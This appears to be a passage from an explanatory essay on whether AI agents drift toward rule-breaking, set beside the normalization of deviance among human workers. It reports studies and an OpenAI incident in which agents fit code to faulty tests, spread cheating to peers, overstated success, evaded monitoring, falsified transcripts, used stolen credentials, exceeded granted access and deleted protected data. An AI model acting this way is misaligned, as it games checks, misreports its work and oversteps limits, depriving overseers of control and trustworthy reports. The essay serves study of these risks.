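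Other evidence counts against gradual drift. *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents* (2026) gave 13 models tasks with a permitted way to finish and a tempting shortcut that exceeded the model's authority. Across 25,207 runs, the more capable models had "drift rates" of 0.43 to 0.61. But most of the overreach was collecting too much data early in the run, so it did not develop gradually. *The Horizon Gap* describes a similar result from a simulated vending-machine business, where some very long runs collapsed suddenly while others stayed profitable.

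OpenAI's agents were more likely to use the unauthorised message board when they had more room to reason. They may simply have had more opportunities to use it. An agent with a constant 1 per cent chance of trying something forbidden at each step would do so at least once in about 10 per cent of ten-step tasks and 63 per cent of hundred-step tasks, without any drift in its behaviour.

### Pressure to finish

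*Don't Leave the Task Unfinished* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents whose instructions conflicted with a documented rule. In one task, an agent had to bring a record store under its size limit, which it could only do by deleting records on legal hold. In another, it had to release software that a manager had not yet approved. The agent could always stop and report the problem.

Across four models, agents broke the rule in 29.2 per cent of runs. When the researchers told them to finish the task, and reminded them up to six times if they tried to stop, the figure rose to 58.3 per cent. The rate for the one commercial model rose from zero to 27.1 per cent. The reminders resemble production pressure, but they also gave agents more chances to give in, since an agent might have to refuse seven times instead of once.

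The user's behaviour also mattered. Under continued pressure, the three open-weights models broke the rule in 65.3 per cent of runs when a scripted user said he trusted them, and in 41.7 per cent when the user asked them to justify their last action. People who approve prompts without reading them are more like the trusting user than the questioning one. In a further test with nobody supervising, an instruction to write down the reason for each decision cut violations from 51.4 to 35.4 per cent.

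These results show that pressure changes what agents do, as Rasmussen would have expected of workers, but not that agents get worse the longer the pressure lasts.

### From one task to the next

Agents that work in teams leave each other code, notes and messages, which also carry rules. *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (2026) points out that a rule written in ordinary language can weaken as agents summarise it, reinterpret it or pass the work on. This differs from reward hacking, in which an agent scores well on a task by a method the task's designers did not intend.

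*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, most of them using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna, on how such cheating spreads. Each agent got a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code could not pass. The instructions forbade writing code to fit the test and told agents to report a task they couldn't complete. Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Agents in teams could read a file of their teammates' earlier code, usually labelled to show whether an automatic check had accepted it.

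| What the agent saw in the file | Share who cheated |
| --- | --- |
| Only honest work | 4% |
| A cheat labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the decision and penalised the teammate | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had almost always rejected | 34% |

The figures come from three experiments, so the rows are only roughly comparable. But approval clearly mattered, as it did when each O-ring decision became a precedent for the next. Barkett and colleagues say normalization results from repeatedly avoiding disaster, whereas these agents usually needed only one accepted example. Many also copied cheats that had been marked as rejected, probably because the file contained working code for a test that always failed without cheating.

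The habit of cheating did not carry over much outside the original conversation. Of the agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70 per cent cheated again on a second problem in the same conversation, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. In networks of 256 agents, cheating on one problem rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the next problem. Those agents seem to have copied a solution without becoming more willing to cheat in general.

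*Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?* (Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty, 2026) examined whether agents also pick up excuses. The researchers told 1,260 agents that their three previous attempts had failed, the only kind of pressure that had increased cheating in an earlier study. A scripted teammate then stayed silent, said it had reported its faulty test, or said it had cheated because "everyone does it".

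| Model | Silent teammate | Honest teammate | Cheating teammate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 78.3% | 45.0% | 98.3% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 78.3% | 73.3% | 90.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 83.3% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 98.3% | 98.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| All models | 62.9% | 55.7% | 66.2% |

Much of the overall effect came from DeepSeek. Among agents that cheated, 13.7 per cent described cheating as normal after hearing from a cheating teammate, compared with 3.4 per cent after hearing nothing. One referred to "the team's established practice", although its only evidence was a single message from an agent it had just met.

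This resembles how the newcomer at the gas plant learned the four-minute check. But the experiments cover a handful of tasks at most and do not show shortcuts accumulating over dozens.

### Across training

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. The grader checks only what its designers built it to check. If a shortcut gets a high score without solving the task, training reinforces it just as it would a good solution.

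Suppose a model takes a shortcut in 1 per cent of attempts. The grader passes 90 per cent of the shortcuts and 60 per cent of the honest attempts, and each round of training changes how common each method is in proportion to its pass rate. The odds of a shortcut then grow by half every round. The model takes the shortcut in about 37 per cent of attempts after 10 rounds and about 97 per cent after 20. Real training is more complicated, but a small advantage can compound in the same way. On a task that nobody can solve honestly, a shortcut may be the only way to earn any reward.

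In its technical report on the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI gave examples from its own training runs. One agent was asked to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It found a flaw that gave it access to the original library, copied the library and received a reward. Another agent had to set the update time of a social media post to a particular value, although the site offered no way to do this. It discovered that its browser had administrator rights, used them to change the time, and was also graded as successful.

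OpenAI then searched the models' written reasoning from past training. It found that cheating had increased during the runs that contributed to the incident, and that attempts to probe systems outside the task had also increased in one of them. In that run, the overall rate of unauthorised messages between agents stayed about the same, but serious ones, such as those sharing data, rose sharply. Rewards may not explain the whole increase, because a model also finds more flaws as it becomes more capable. OpenAI could test this by repeating part of a run with the flaws fixed.

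Of the three timescales, training most resembles the drift Rasmussen described. Training keeps the variations that score well, much as workers keep those that save effort, and the written instructions can stay the same. Training also produces lasting habits. In early July, OpenAI took offline the service that hosted the agents' first message board. Agents then built another, and they came from a model trained while the first board was in use. OpenAI thinks this training probably made the idea of building a message board more obvious to them.

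### Did the agents act because their peers did?

In *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter*, the economist Daron Acemoglu (2026) quotes the reasoning of an agent that knew the attack on Hugging Face was out of bounds: "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." According to the summary above his article, the agents acted "because peers were doing it", and Axios' *The 5 craziest discoveries from OpenAI's HuggingFace investigation* (2026) called this the prevailing logic. Acemoglu himself puts more emphasis on training toward narrow targets.

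The order of events doesn't fit the summary well. Wijk and colleagues found that the agents that went looking for a way to cheat usually had impossible tasks, and that they came across other agents while looking. The agent that started the main message board was asking for help with such a task and had no other agent on that board to imitate. According to OpenAI, 22 per cent of the test's tasks had never been solved by any model, but those tasks made up 93 per cent of the ones discussed on the board.

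Peers could still have influenced the agents that arrived later. About 1,200 agents used the board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. But many had found the board because they were already trying to cheat, so their joining does not show that the others persuaded them. Criminologists face the same problem when delinquents choose delinquent friends, which is why Ozer and colleagues assigned teammates at random. The board also supplied stolen credentials and working techniques, so an agent might have joined because others had made the attack possible, whether or not they had made it seem acceptable.

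The experimental evidence is mixed for GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident. Every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, including Sol, cheated more after seeing an accepted cheat. In the study by Ozer and colleagues, Sol cheated every time and never read its teammate's message. In 86 per cent of cases, it had fitted its code to the faulty test before the teammate wrote anything. Neither study included the internal OpenAI model that did most of the hacking.

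Peers probably helped the attack spread, and they certainly made it easier. But along with peer messages, OpenAI lists two other causes, the agents' impossible tasks and their trained reluctance to give up.

### How agents differ from workers

At the gas plant, the shortened check had to pass from one operator to another. Copies of the same model can share a habit from the start, so replacing a cheating agent with another copy may change nothing. However, a model that cheats as a worker can still catch cheating as a reviewer. Vaid used GPT-5.6 Luna in both roles, and the reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, although agents running on the same model often cheated.

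Speed and scale also change the problem. OpenAI's agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages in about five days. A habit that appears once in 1,000 tasks might never trouble a small crew, but a company running 100,000 tasks a week would see it about 100 times. With that many tasks, investigators can also measure a rare behaviour without waiting years for enough cases.

Agents leave much fuller records than the operators who signed for a ten-minute check. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe cases of agents evading monitoring in about 2 per cent of them, and severe cases of agents overstating their success in a similar share. CAISI, a US government body that evaluates AI, has searched its old test records for cheating that it missed at the time. Checking such records is more useful than asking the agent whether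 it cheated. Constantin (2026), in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, reports that most of the five models in a British government test would not admit to cheating.

The records are not fully reliable, though. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection that predates the July findings, contained no case of an agent effectively erasing evidence from its logs. Wijk and colleagues later found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7 per cent of the evaluated transcripts. OpenAI maintains that none of the tampering it observed affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders and monitors. An agent's written reasoning can also omit the real cause of its actions.

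A company can reset an agent but not a crew. Deleting the conversation and the shared notes should remove a habit stored only there. A habit learned in training survives a reset, and retraining may hide it rather than remove it. Vaid cites research in which developers penalised models whose reasoning revealed an intention to cheat. Under strong pressure, the models kept cheating but stopped writing down the intention.

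### Cheating rates in December 2026

In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which compares how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and that the company runs each variant five times. The test counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scorer, reaches a goal in a way that defeats the goal's purpose, or crosses a boundary. In one scenario, an agent asked to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using. The published rate is the average across the 25 scenarios.

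| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
| --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 14.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. The range for Claude Opus 5.5 is 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its exact rank means little, but the gap between the top and bottom of the table is far too large to be due to chance.

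None of these figures is evidence of drift, which requires a change over time. Gemini 3.8 Flash may have cheated just as often when Google finished training it, and GPT-6.2 Astra's low rate could be higher than it was halfway through training. Claude Opus 5.5 cheated less than Claude Opus 5, but they are separate releases, and Anthropic may have changed many things between them.

A model's cheating rate also depends on its instructions. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models the same 23 hacking tasks under three sets of instructions. Cheating fell from 33.0 per cent to 8.5 per cent when the instructions listed forbidden methods and warned that cheating meant failure, although four models cheated more under some of the warnings. A company that tightened its instructions between two tests could therefore mistake the effect for an improvement in the model.

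### Telling drift from a constant tendency

Researchers could test whether shortcuts accumulate from task to task by giving agents a chain of 20 tasks, each with an honest solution and a tempting shortcut. They would shuffle the tasks in each chain so that later tasks were no harder on average. In one group, agents would start each task afresh. In a second, they would keep their own notes and see which work had passed. A third group would also keep notes, but with every trace of a shortcut removed.

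If the agents' tendency to cheat were constant, the rate of cheating would stay the same over time in all three groups. If cheating rose only in the second group, the agents would be learning from their own unpunished shortcuts. If it rose in both groups with notes, that would suggest another cause, such as long notes crowding out the rules.

If the true rates on the last task were 10 per cent without notes and 15 per cent with them, researchers would need about 700 chains per group, or 42,000 tasks across the three groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. Ozer and colleagues paid about four cents per agent in model fees, so the experiment would cost around $1,700 if its tasks were as short as theirs. A comparable study of hazardous plants would need thousands of sites and many years.

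To test for drift within a task, researchers could place the same temptation at step 10, 50 or 200 and count only what the agent does at that point. Longer tasks would then not show more shortcuts just because they offer more opportunities. Some agents would have an earlier shortcut in their record, and others would have an equally long record of honest work.

Testing the effect of training requires a different comparison, which only a developer could easily make. The developer would train two copies of a model on the same tasks, one with a grader that shortcuts can fool and one with a repaired grader, and regularly test both on tasks that neither had seen. If cheating rose only in the copy with the faulty grader, the rewards would be the cause. If it rose equally in both, there would have to be another cause, such as growing skill at finding flaws.
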